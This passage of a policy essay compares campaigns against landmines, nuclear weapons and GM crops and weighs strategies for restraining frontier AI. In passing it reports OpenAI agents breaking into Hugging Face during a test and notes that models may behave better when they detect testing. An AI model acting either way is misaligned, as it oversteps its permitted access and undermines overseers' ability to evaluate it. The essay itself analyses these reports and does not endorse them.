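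The American ranking relies on people's guesses about what would move them, a weakness that the British trial partly avoids. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but on Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do, with pictures of floods close to home, worked better. A forced choice also can't show that the losing message puts anyone off. Warnings about extinction might still move more people than saying nothing, and Hoes and Gilardi found that they do raise concern.

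Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage most with things that affect their own lives, but concede that they have not tested these explanations on AI. A simpler explanation is that people don't believe the warnings, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence for it. Engagious, an American research firm, had conservative and liberal men and women turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August it described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophe then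 stopped sounding like fearmongering.

If fear of death were the main obstacle, a more believable threat should have made listeners more defensive. But these were focus groups, the firm does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, including adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The result is still a reason to repeat the other tests, since both rankings predate the break-in.

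Even people who believe the warning may not act on it. In a poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets (UC Merced 2025, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*).

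### What disruptive protest does to a movement

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published the best-known experimental evidence against disruptive protest in 2020. In six experiments, people read about or watched protests whose tactics ranged from marches to blocked highways and vandalism. The protesters included animal rights activists and opponents of Trump and of abortion. Participants consistently supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its cause. This happened largely regardless of their politics. Feinberg and his colleagues found that people who thought a tactic immoral felt they had less in common with the protesters, and traced the effect to this.

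Two years later Willer and Feinberg, with the sociologist Brent Simpson, published results that seem to point the other way. They studied the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderates. In two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and on climate change, participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more. The moderate group's description had not changed, but it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical group with extreme demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

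These findings are compatible because the first set of experiments measured support for the disruptive group and its cause, while the second measured support for a moderate group in the same movement. A movement's moderate organisations could gain members even as sympathy for their goals falls.

Outside the laboratory, the main evidence comes from protests by Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022 its members climbed gantries over London's M25 orbital motorway and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues used YouGov surveys of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

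An increase of three points in a fortnight is small, and nobody assigned people at random to hear about the protest. A UN climate conference was under way at the same time and may have helped Friends of the Earth too. The surveys came from Social Change Lab, which lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. That fund has also paid for Just Stop Oil's work. This could raise a suspicion of bias, but the group has also published results unfavourable to disruptive protest. In its *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, disruptive animal rights protests worsened people's attitudes to animals and made them less willing to help. The group adds that its later research suggests the backlash does not last.

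Participants in the laboratory experiments give their opinion minutes after reading about a blocked road, so the results don't show how their views change later. Some of the anger fades, and people may go on remembering the issue. But remembering the issue matters less when almost everyone already knows about it, as with climate change, and nobody has shown that the anger always fades before the memory does.

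The flank effect is less certain for frontier AI than for climate change. Most Britons had heard of Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth and could tell them apart. Few people could name a moderate AI safety organisation, so blocking a door at OpenAI can't make a familiar group look reasonable by comparison. Many people may first hear of the movement through such a protest, and for them the 2020 experiments are the better guide. In a Social Change Lab survey of 120 academics who study social movements, about seven in ten thought disruption was effective for issues that already had wide awareness and support, but only about three in ten thought so for issues that were well known but unpopular. AI risk fits neither description, since many people share the worry but rank it low.

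No published experiment seems to have tested reactions to an AI protest. The closest study is *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), whose catalogue of disputes includes the 2023 pause letter and the hunger strike outside Anthropic. It also covers a campaign in the small town of Peculiar, Missouri, where the board of aldermen voted in October 2024 to remove data centres from the permitted uses of land. Residents were asking a local board for something it could grant in one vote, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tactics work better. Experiments also don't measure how people inside the companies react. According to the essay on GM protests, confrontation could alienate allies in AI laboratories, such as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

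### Protests and votes in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied votes instead of stated opinions. In a 2020 article, he compared American counties near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 with similar counties farther away. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Wasow estimated that it moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

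Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of violence from other differences between places that had riots and places that didn't. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, there were fewer riots where it rained. Rain in April should affect votes in November only through the riots, so the difference in voting between wet and dry counties shows the riots' effect. The method fails if those counties differed in some other way that affected voting that year, and the wide range of his estimate leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

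Wasow traced both effects to the news. Coverage of nonviolent marchers focused on civil rights, especially when police attacked them, while coverage of riots focused on crime and disorder. Politicians' speeches followed the coverage. Most voters therefore saw the protests as reporters presented them. Experiments skip this step when the researchers write the description of the protest themselves.

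Wasow's results look more favorable to disruption than the 2020 experiments partly because he classified protests differently. Feinberg and his colleagues counted a blocked highway as extreme, whereas Wasow counted an illegal sit-in as nonviolent. Sit-ins were unpopular too. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans said that sit-ins, "freedom buses" and similar demonstrations would hurt Black people's chances of integration in the South. Three years later, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act. People can dislike a protest and still come to vote for what it demanded, so a drop in approval doesn't prove that a tactic has failed.

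Even violence does not always push voters the same way. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that voters shifted towards liberal positions on local ballot measures after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, as more people near the riot registered to vote and did so as Democrats. Those voters lived near the conditions that provoked the riot and were deciding on local spending, whereas many of the voters Wasow studied saw riots on television and were choosing a president. Nearly everyone would learn of a firebomb at an executive's house through the news, which is closer to the situation Wasow studied, where violence hurt the protesters' cause.

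### Legislators and negotiators

Almost all the message tests used ordinary adults, not legislators. ControlAI has won over British parliamentarians with the warning that came last in both public rankings. This is consistent with the rankings, because a politician in a private briefing has more time than someone choosing among slogans and can question the speaker. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did test AI specialists, giving each of them one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. The 111 participants were split into groups of fewer than thirty, too small to detect anything but a large difference.

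Two studies suggest that legislators respond when they learn what their own voters want, though neither involved disruption or an unfamiliar danger. Before a vote in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's House of Representatives the results of a poll of their own districts. Those members voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 by comparing places where it rained that day with places where it didn't. Where it was dry, more people came, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Lobbyists for AI rules could run a test like the one in New Mexico by choosing at random which legislators to brief first.

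Experiments like these can't test a treaty negotiation. Delegates follow instructions from their capitals, as Russia's did in Geneva in November 2026, and a message that persuaded a delegate would not change those instructions. The governments that matter most for frontier AI are those of the United States and China, and two are too few for a randomised experiment. In China, campaigners who staged the protests in these studies would also face the police before reaching an audience, so findings from American and British volunteers are a poor guide to what might persuade the Chinese government.

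## Why some campaigns won and others stalled

Campaigners won treaties on landmines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions, and kept GM crops out of most European fields. They have so far failed to win a treaty on killer robots or a moratorium on gene drives. The usual explanations for the difference are the number of victims, the clarity of the ban and how much the owners wanted the technology, but each has exceptions. Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, because the strongest states own them and value them more than any other weapon.

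### Two campaigns against nuclear weapons

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Opponents could not easily call this surrender because both sides would stop together, and people could understand it without knowing anything about missiles. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg's Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won over nearly all peace groups as well as mainstream religious, professional and labour organisations. About a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. That autumn some 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals. About 60% voted in favour, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, and the proposals won in eight of nine states, according to The Nation's *Remembering June 12*.

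The freeze never became national policy. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983, and the Senate voted it down that October. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat whose party platform included it. Most Americans evidently liked the idea but did not base their vote for president on it.

The campaign's defenders say it changed Reagan's views. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) recounts that Reagan at first suggested the Soviets had manipulated the protesters, but later told the protesters "I'm with you". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range ones in 1991.

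The best evidence that protesters had influence concerns the 1987 treaty, and it points to Europeans more than Americans. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", offering to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the peace activist Mary Kaldor that his colleagues had taken the idea from her movement's banners. They had adopted it partly to undercut the movement and justify their own build-up. In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted much the same terms.

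Reagan also answered the movement with promises. Santese's *The SDI* notes that he announced a missile defence programme in March 1983, when he was under domestic pressure and Congress was about to vote on the freeze. The Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th anniversary June 12 peace rally* credits the era with large arms cuts, but argues that Reagan took away the movement's momentum by embracing disarmament, and that people lost sight of the freeze itself.

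Historians disagree about how much the nuclear freeze movement achieved, largely according to their allegiance. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that Reagan's historians play the movement down, while former members wrote most of the movement's own history. Henry Maar's book *Freeze!* argues from the other side that the campaign changed Reagan's rhetoric and policies, and the reviewer in Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* says he has made a similar argument. Wittner goes further and, according to Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, thinks public opinion was the critical factor in sixty years of nuclear restraint. He also sees a correlation between the movement's peaks and arms control, but a frightening crisis can cause both protest and arms control. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* traces much of the Cold War's arms control to the Cuban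 missile crisis of 1962, which alarmed governments as well as protesters.

Most likely, protest made Reagan want to be seen negotiating and supplied one of his proposals. Turning that into a treaty took a new Soviet leader, who came to power in 1985. By then the American movement was well past its peak.

Campaigners for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty went ahead without any nuclear-armed government. They built on the cluster munition campaign and its partnerships with friendly officials, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion does to people, where survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests testified. The UN General Assembly recommended negotiations in 2016, and governments adopted the treaty the next year. The organisers expected a majority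 of governments to set the norm and stigma to then influence the rest.

The nuclear ban treaty has 75 parties and 26 more signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). None of them has nuclear weapons. At their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a way of helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off the trust fund meant to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

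Meanwhile, nuclear arsenals are growing. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limits for the first time since 1972. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that nuclear-armed states have increased their spending on these weapons.

Supporters can fairly answer that the nuclear ban took effect only in 2021 and that stigma takes time to build. But unlike giving up mines, joining the ban does not make a country safer, and almost every member had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to build a bomb.

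### The cases side by side

In the table, "Who had to consent" means the people or governments that had to agree before campaigners could get what they asked for. The table omits embryo editing and mirror bacteria because each country has made its own rules on them.

| Case | Visible victims | Clear definition | Value to its owners | Who had to consent | Forum rule | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
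| Landmines | thousands a year | yes | low for most signatories in 1997 | governments that joined | two-thirds vote | treaty, 1997 | five members left in 2025–26 |
| Blinding lasers | almost none | yes, narrow | low | every CCW member | consensus | protocol, 1995 | no confirmed use in war |
| Cluster munitions | yes, fewer than mines | settled during the talks | moderate | governments that joined | voting allowed, never needed | treaty, 2008 | one member left in 2025 |
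| Killer robots | hardly any identifiable | disputed until 2026 | high and rising | every CCW member | consensus | no treaty | – |
| GM crops, Europe | none | yes | high for seed firms, low for shops | supermarkets, a minority of governments | 26 of 87 votes could block a crop | off the shelves, approvals stopped | still few fields, looser rules for edited plants from 2028 |
| GM crops, United States | none | yes | high for firms and farmers | food companies, regulators, Congress | no approval vote | a few products withdrawn | little to reverse |
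| Recombinant DNA | none | yes | high, but most work could resume | a few laboratories | voluntary | seven-month pause, then guidelines | guidelines still in force |
| Gene drives | none | yes | high for malaria researchers | every member of the biodiversity convention | consensus | calls for caution, no moratorium | – |
| Nuclear freeze | Hiroshima, Nagasaki, test sites | yes | very high | both superpowers | either could refuse | no freeze, later cuts | last limits expired in 2026 |
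| Nuclear ban | as above | yes | very high | governments that joined | vote | treaty, 2017 | members had no weapons to give up |

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions needed the consent only of governments willing to join, and most of those gave up little. The laser campaign needed the consent of every CCW member, including the United States, but none of them wanted the weapon much. European opponents of GM crops needed the cooperation of supermarkets, which had nothing to gain from the crops, and biologists in 1974 needed only one another's agreement. Campaigners on killer robots, gene drives and the nuclear freeze needed agreement from someone who wanted the technology. Sponsors of the nuclear ban got a treaty because they stopped seeking agreement from the nuclear-armed states, which have ignored it.

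### Victims, definitions and military value

*Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald 2017), the best-known comparison of these campaigns, appeared in November 2017, days before the CCW's experts first met on killer robots. It attributed the landmine treaty to strong leadership of a broad coalition, publicity, arguments grounded in the laws of war, and access to governments through the UN. The killer robots campaign had all four, and even shared some leaders with the landmine campaign, so Horowitz and Macdonald looked for other differences. They found three obstacles: nobody agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, the weapons had caused no known casualties, and armies might find them very useful. They thought the last was potentially the most important.

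The forecast that a treaty would be harder to get has held up for nine years. The account of the UN's part in the landmine treaty is less convincing. The CCW meetings gave campaigners a place to lobby, but governments agreed on the treaty only after moving the talks elsewhere.

Casualties explain less about why campaigns succeed than people tend to think. Governments banned blinding lasers, which had almost no victims, and GM crops had no known victims at all. Some weapons with a great many victims have not been banned. Explosive weapons killed or injured an estimated 280,000 civilians between 2013 and 2023, mostly in towns and other populated areas, yet in 2022 governments adopted only a non-binding political declaration on the subject. Since 2009, Human Rights Watch has sought stricter rules on incendiary weapons, which cause terrible burns. Cuba and Russia blocked even informal consultations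 on them in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Victims and their testimony seem to persuade governments with little at stake, such as most of those at the cluster munition talks, more than governments that want to keep the weapon.

A clear definition matters even less as a starting condition. Horowitz and Macdonald note that governments agreed to ban landmines first and settled the definition later. They thought autonomous weapons would need a definition first because the category is so broad. The CCW's experts now have one, but its members still have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. Nuclear weapons are easier to define than anything else in the table, but that has not helped the campaign against them. Governments that want to keep a weapon can always object to the wording, so arguments over definitions are often a result of opposition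 to a ban.

A weapon's value to its owners explains the outcomes better. States valued lasers less than killer robots, and old mines less than nuclear warheads, and the campaigns against lasers and old mines got further. Sweden's nuclear programme also supports this explanation. Harrison describes how the country pursued a bomb from the 1940s, had the means to build one by the late 1950s, and formally gave up the programme in 1968. Protesters had helped to turn opinion against the bomb, but the governing Social Democrats also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and wanted the money for the welfare state.

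People who use this explanation often reason in a circle, though, because they infer that a weapon had little value from the fact that armies gave it up. It is fairer to judge a weapon's value by what armies said and bought beforehand, and that evidence fits the explanation less well. The US Army was buying a rifle laser, and Britain had fought to keep its M85 cluster shell. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, notes that people once considered mines and cluster bombs indispensable, and that negotiating over a weapon can itself lower its perceived value. Perceived value can rise too, as it did for Finland after Russia invaded Ukraine.

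GM crops are the clearest exception. They were worth a great deal to Monsanto, but Monsanto lost in Europe because the campaign did not need its consent. A campaign's chances depend on how much the technology is worth to whoever can stop the campaign, and the forum's rules help determine who that is. Russia used a consensus rule to hold up talks on killer robots, but blinding lasers were banned under the same rule because no government cared enough to veto the ban. Majority voting produced a nuclear weapons treaty that has not removed any warheads. Campaigners against gene drives lost under consensus at the biodiversity convention and under majority voting at the IUCN.

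This points to two things campaigners can influence, although one could object that it is close to a truism, since people generally agree to things that demand little of them. Campaigners can choose a forum or a target that makes the strongest opponent's consent unnecessary, as Canada did in 1996 and Greenpeace did with supermarkets. They can also make something easier to give up, or discredit a claim that it is essential. If they do only the first, they get a rule that the owners ignore.

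### What campaigners have concluded

Practitioners have grown more pessimistic. In *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, a brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024) trace a series of agreements from the landmine campaign to the nuclear ban, and note growing concern that this kind of campaigning is losing momentum. In a companion brief, *Navigating the Current Realities of Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* (2024), they warn that the earlier roadmaps may no longer be viable. Money is harder to find, governments are more divided, and trust in international institutions has fallen.

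Harvard's guide for campaigners, *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), is more hopeful. Bonnie Docherty of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and her student Victoria Yusupov interviewed fourteen campaigners about how to campaign in bad times. Global funding for humanitarian groups fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025, leaving less money to document harm or bring survivors to conferences. Visas and passes for UN meetings in New York have become harder to get. The public is also frightened. In a European Commission survey published in February 2026, 68% of Europeans thought their country was under threat.

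The interviewees' most useful advice is to spend less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on ministers, legislators and voters at home. History supports this, since both Britain's change of mind on cluster munitions and the departures from the landmine treaty came from decisions in national capitals. Docherty and her co-authors think local groups will campaign better than foreign ones because they understand their country's fears. They also suggest less familiar allies. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), for example, works with an Italian bank that informs its clients about disarmament and encourages them to press politicians.

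They also recommend that campaigners tie their cause to national security, arguing that banning a weapon keeps it out of an enemy's arsenal. That is true only if the enemy joins the ban. Russia has not joined the landmine ban, so the argument is weakest among its neighbours, where campaigners most need it.

Docherty and Yusupov also want campaigners to blame setbacks on particular governments or on procedures such as consensus, and not to treat them as evidence that the norms have failed. They point to the General Assembly's vote of 164 to 6 on autonomous weapons in December 2025. They are partly right, since Russia did use the consensus rule to stop a treaty mandate. But a government that vetoes a text because it wants the weapon would presumably not sign that text in a forum without a veto. They interviewed only disarmament advocates. An official who had recommended leaving the landmine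 treaty might have told Docherty and Yusupov which arguments came closest to changing his mind.

### What ten cases can show

Ten cases cannot settle which explanation is right. Even if each of the table's five possible causes, from victims to forum rule, could only be present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and ten campaigns can cover at most ten of them. Blinding lasers and killer robots are useful to compare because they share a forum, a consensus rule and a lack of victims. But they differ in definition and military value, so this comparison alone cannot show which of the two mattered. The European and American campaigns against GM crops can also be compared, but their circumstances differed in several ways too.

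The cases are not independent either. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that successive weapons campaigns overlap partly because reusing a coalition that has learned to work together takes fewer resources than building a new one. After the landmine treaty, sceptics called it a one-off. According to the Harvard Gazette, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch answered them by pointing to the cluster munition treaty, for which "we used the same approach". The second treaty shows that the method could work twice, but it is weaker evidence than a success by unconnected campaigners would have been, because the same people used the method on a similar weapon with many of the same governments.

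Researchers also tend to pick campaigns that became famous, most of which won something. A coalition has sought a ban on depleted uranium ammunition since 2003 without getting one, and it seldom appears in these comparisons. Campaigns that failed unnoticed left historians little to study. If many of those campaigns also had survivors, lawyers and good publicity, these advantages matter less than the successes suggest. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that rivalry leads NGOs to start some campaigns without the money or political support to succeed, which implies more failures than the literature covers.

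Many of the people who write about the campaigns also took part in them. Docherty has worked on several of the treaties. PRIO's *The Humanitarian Disarmament Roundtable*, the project behind the Oslo briefs, received money from Norway's foreign ministry, which sponsored the cluster munition ban. The project's team included Steffen Kongstad, a retired ambassador who had worked on that ban. These writers know the cases very well, but they also have reasons to believe that campaigning made the difference.

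The end of the Cold War may also explain much of what these campaigns achieved. Governments adopted the laser, landmine and cluster munition bans between 1995 and 2008, when the United States had no equal and most European governments felt safe. The EU consortium, a network of research institutes, thinks stigma restrained the United States much more than other military powers because the United States fought most of the wars in question. If so, the campaigners may have been skilful but also lucky in their timing. The recent departures from the landmine treaty fit this explanation.

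The Harvard guide offers the cluster munition treaty as a counterexample, because governments negotiated it in the wake of the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks. But those wars were far from most of the governments that signed, and did not make them fear invasion. The ban on biological weapons is a better counterexample, because governments agreed to it in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War. International tension therefore does not rule out a ban. However, both superpowers backed that treaty, and the United States had already renounced the weapons on its own. Campaigns that went around the great powers have succeeded only in the quieter period, apart from the nuclear treaty.

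### Putting a number on protest

For each case, Harrison estimated how much the protests changed the probability of the outcome. He estimates that they raised the probability of Europe's moratorium on new GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. If the moratorium had a 90% chance with the protests, for example, it would have had a 40 to 60% chance without them.

His other estimates vary a lot. He gives the Freeze 20 to 40 points for Reagan's change of direction but 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed. That gap is sensible, because a speech depends on one politician who reads the polls, while a treaty also needs an adversary to agree. He gives protest 10 to 30 points for Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations, 5 to 15 for Kazakhstan's surrender of the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, and 1 to 15 for Sweden. He gives 40 to 70 for Britain's climate policy in 2019.

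He acknowledged that these figures rest on little research. He did the work as a summer project, spent two to four hours on most cases, and asked experts to tell him what he had missed. The exception was GM crops, which he had studied at length for a separate essay. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. The ranges are his judgements, and he shows no calculation behind them. Most are wide enough to overlap, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns.

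His estimate for GM crops is plausible, because a few governments with worried voters could stop approvals. But some of those voters were hostile before Greenpeace's protests got going, so some delay was quite possible without the protests.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the hours. Harrison looked for technologies that governments or researchers had restrained and where protest might have helped, so nearly every case ended at least partly in the protesters' favour. He discusses two cancelled experiments in geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). Harvard researchers planned to test equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles, but put the test on hold about a month after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harrison gives protest 30 to 60 points for that case but only 10 to 30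 for a British experiment, because its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent. Both were small university projects that were easy to abandon. His list leaves out the American campaign against GM crops, and the same method would presumably give a figure close to zero for most of the crops that campaign opposed.

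## Which strategies suit frontier AI and which backfired

Greenpeace could drive GM soybeans off European shelves because supermarkets lost almost nothing by refusing them. A tactic works in a new campaign only if the conditions it relied on also exist there. Some of these conditions exist for frontier AI and others are missing, though legislators could create a few of the missing ones.

### Victims and accepted rules

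Campaigners who show victims need people whose injuries an audience can trace to the product. Nobody has died in an AI catastrophe, so AI campaigners have no survivors to bring to a conference, but they do have people who say AI has harmed them in other ways. In October 2026 eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. The attorneys general followed the consumer-protection template of New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

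Preventing harms like these requires a different remedy from the one most campaigners on catastrophic risk want. If OpenAI lost in court, it could check its users' ages, change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers and go on training larger models. Campaigners who used a harmed child as evidence of extinction risk could also fairly be accused of exploiting the child. The better reason to support such cases is that once a court has held a developer liable for what its model tells a teenager, the developer will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for what its agents do to somebody else's servers. Logs such as those from the Hugging Face break-in are better evidence of loss of control than victims are.

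Grafting needs a rule that people already accept and that plausibly covers the new case. Product safety is the most familiar candidate. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of treaty proposals, notes that advanced AI does not face the same oversight as other high-risk sectors, and voters can find that odd without having an opinion about superintelligence. But product law mostly concerns what a company sells, and a rule that began at the point of sale would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

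An appeal to consent fills that gap, because the people at risk from a test never agreed to it. Governments do expose people to risks without asking each of them, as when they approve a chemical plant, but the official who approves the plant answers to voters. Consent is therefore a good argument for requiring a licence or a vote, but a poor one for a permanent ban, since voters might approve the test.

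The killer robots campaign's principle of human control fits loss of control best, because human control is what people fear losing. Heads of government already use the language. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports a warning from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. "Human control" is vague, as it was in Geneva, and a developer could claim to have it because an employee watches a screen. A law can make the phrase more precise by requiring developers to show that they can confine a model and shut it down. California's vetoed bill would have required the ability to shut a model down.

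### A ban or a duty to prove safety

Campaigners for a bright-line ban need a line that outsiders can tell has been crossed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. Most people would probably find this practice alarming, but an inspector would struggle to say when it had begun. Programmers already use AI to write code for its successors, and the human share of the work can shrink for years without the process becoming autonomous on any particular day.

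Computation is easier to observe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training and to check compliance by tracking AI chips. Such a limit is crude because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a model that just reaches the limit today would need only a ninth as much in two years. The proposal therefore also prohibits dangerous research, which is much harder to police than large clusters of chips.

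If developers have to prove that their systems are safe, nobody has to fix the line between permitted and banned systems in advance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) borrows this idea from other high-risk fields. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, has to satisfy a regulator that the risk is acceptably low, and the regulator does not have to prove that the station is dangerous. The same rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the side that holds the data, as the Oslo process did with cluster munitions.

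Nobody knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but they have no comparable test of whether a much more capable model would keep obeying its developer, partly because a model may behave better when it detects a test. A strict regulator would therefore turn a duty to prove safety into a ban, and a lenient one would accept paperwork that proves little.

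Advocates can answer that missing evidence is a reason to wait. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making models pursue their intended goals, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A company ought to tell the regulator this before a release, without anyone having to resign. The argument for waiting is persuasive only if the regulator says beforehand what evidence would be enough. The Philippine court that stopped Golden Rice until its developers proved it safe had no such standard, and a rule without one can block almost anything.

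A duty to prove safety belongs in domestic law because it relies on a regulator that both companies and voters trust to weigh evidence. For a treaty, the crude limit is probably better. Governments that distrust each other would not accept each other's judgement of a model's safety, but they might agree on a count of chips.

### Expert persuasion

Scientists persuade governments best when they broadly agree and have nothing to gain. AI researchers disagree about the probability of extinction, and many of the best informed own shares in AI companies. Even so, they no longer struggle to get politicians' attention. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister to support international safeguards on superintelligence. In *Patience on AI*, the analyst Nick Patience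 (2026) wrote that in one fortnight the resignation moved Congress and Parliament, and "kill-switch bills" appeared on three continents.

A minister who doubts the experts can dismiss their warnings as marketing, and Darren Jones has allowed that they might be. Campaigners can reduce that doubt by asking experts for narrower statements. A minister could agree with the 2023 statement on extinction and do nothing. Many researchers who reject the word "extinction" would support a statement that no company can yet verify how a more capable model will behave, and that statement leads directly to a rule about testing.

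Expert persuasion is the easiest of these strategies to recommend because it costs little and has already changed what politicians say. It isn't enough on its own, because experts can't threaten politicians with lost votes or companies with a boycott.

### A treaty without the United States and China

A treaty among willing states works if each member benefits whatever outsiders do, as with landmines, or if members have some power over outsiders. Renouncing frontier AI would not protect a state from what outsiders build, so a treaty on it would need the second. Campaigners have suggested chips, markets and stigma as sources of that power.

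Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that a middle power can gain leverage by dominating one segment of the chip supply chain. The standard example is ASML, a Dutch company that makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together refused to supply developers who broke the rules, those developers would eventually run short of computing power.

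In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this idea by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about a real dispute. From 2022 to 2024, Washington pressed the Dutch to stop ASML selling a slightly older type of machine to China. The Dutch seem to have had less leverage than it first appeared. They took months to impose controls, but Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. ASML kept shipping under licence, so China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, but the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans complained about the volume.

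The former American officials held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of them cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason. They could have applied American export law to foreign goods made with American technology at any time, an option one of them called a "pistol on the table". ASML's best machines depend on a light source from a subsidiary in San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would have ruined ASML along with its customers.

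Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage over a great power only if the great power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies, would lose more from a cut-off, and could not break the middle power's resistance by escalating. The Netherlands, acting alone, meets only the first condition. A coalition of chip-making countries would do better on the second, but it would be weakest on the third because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

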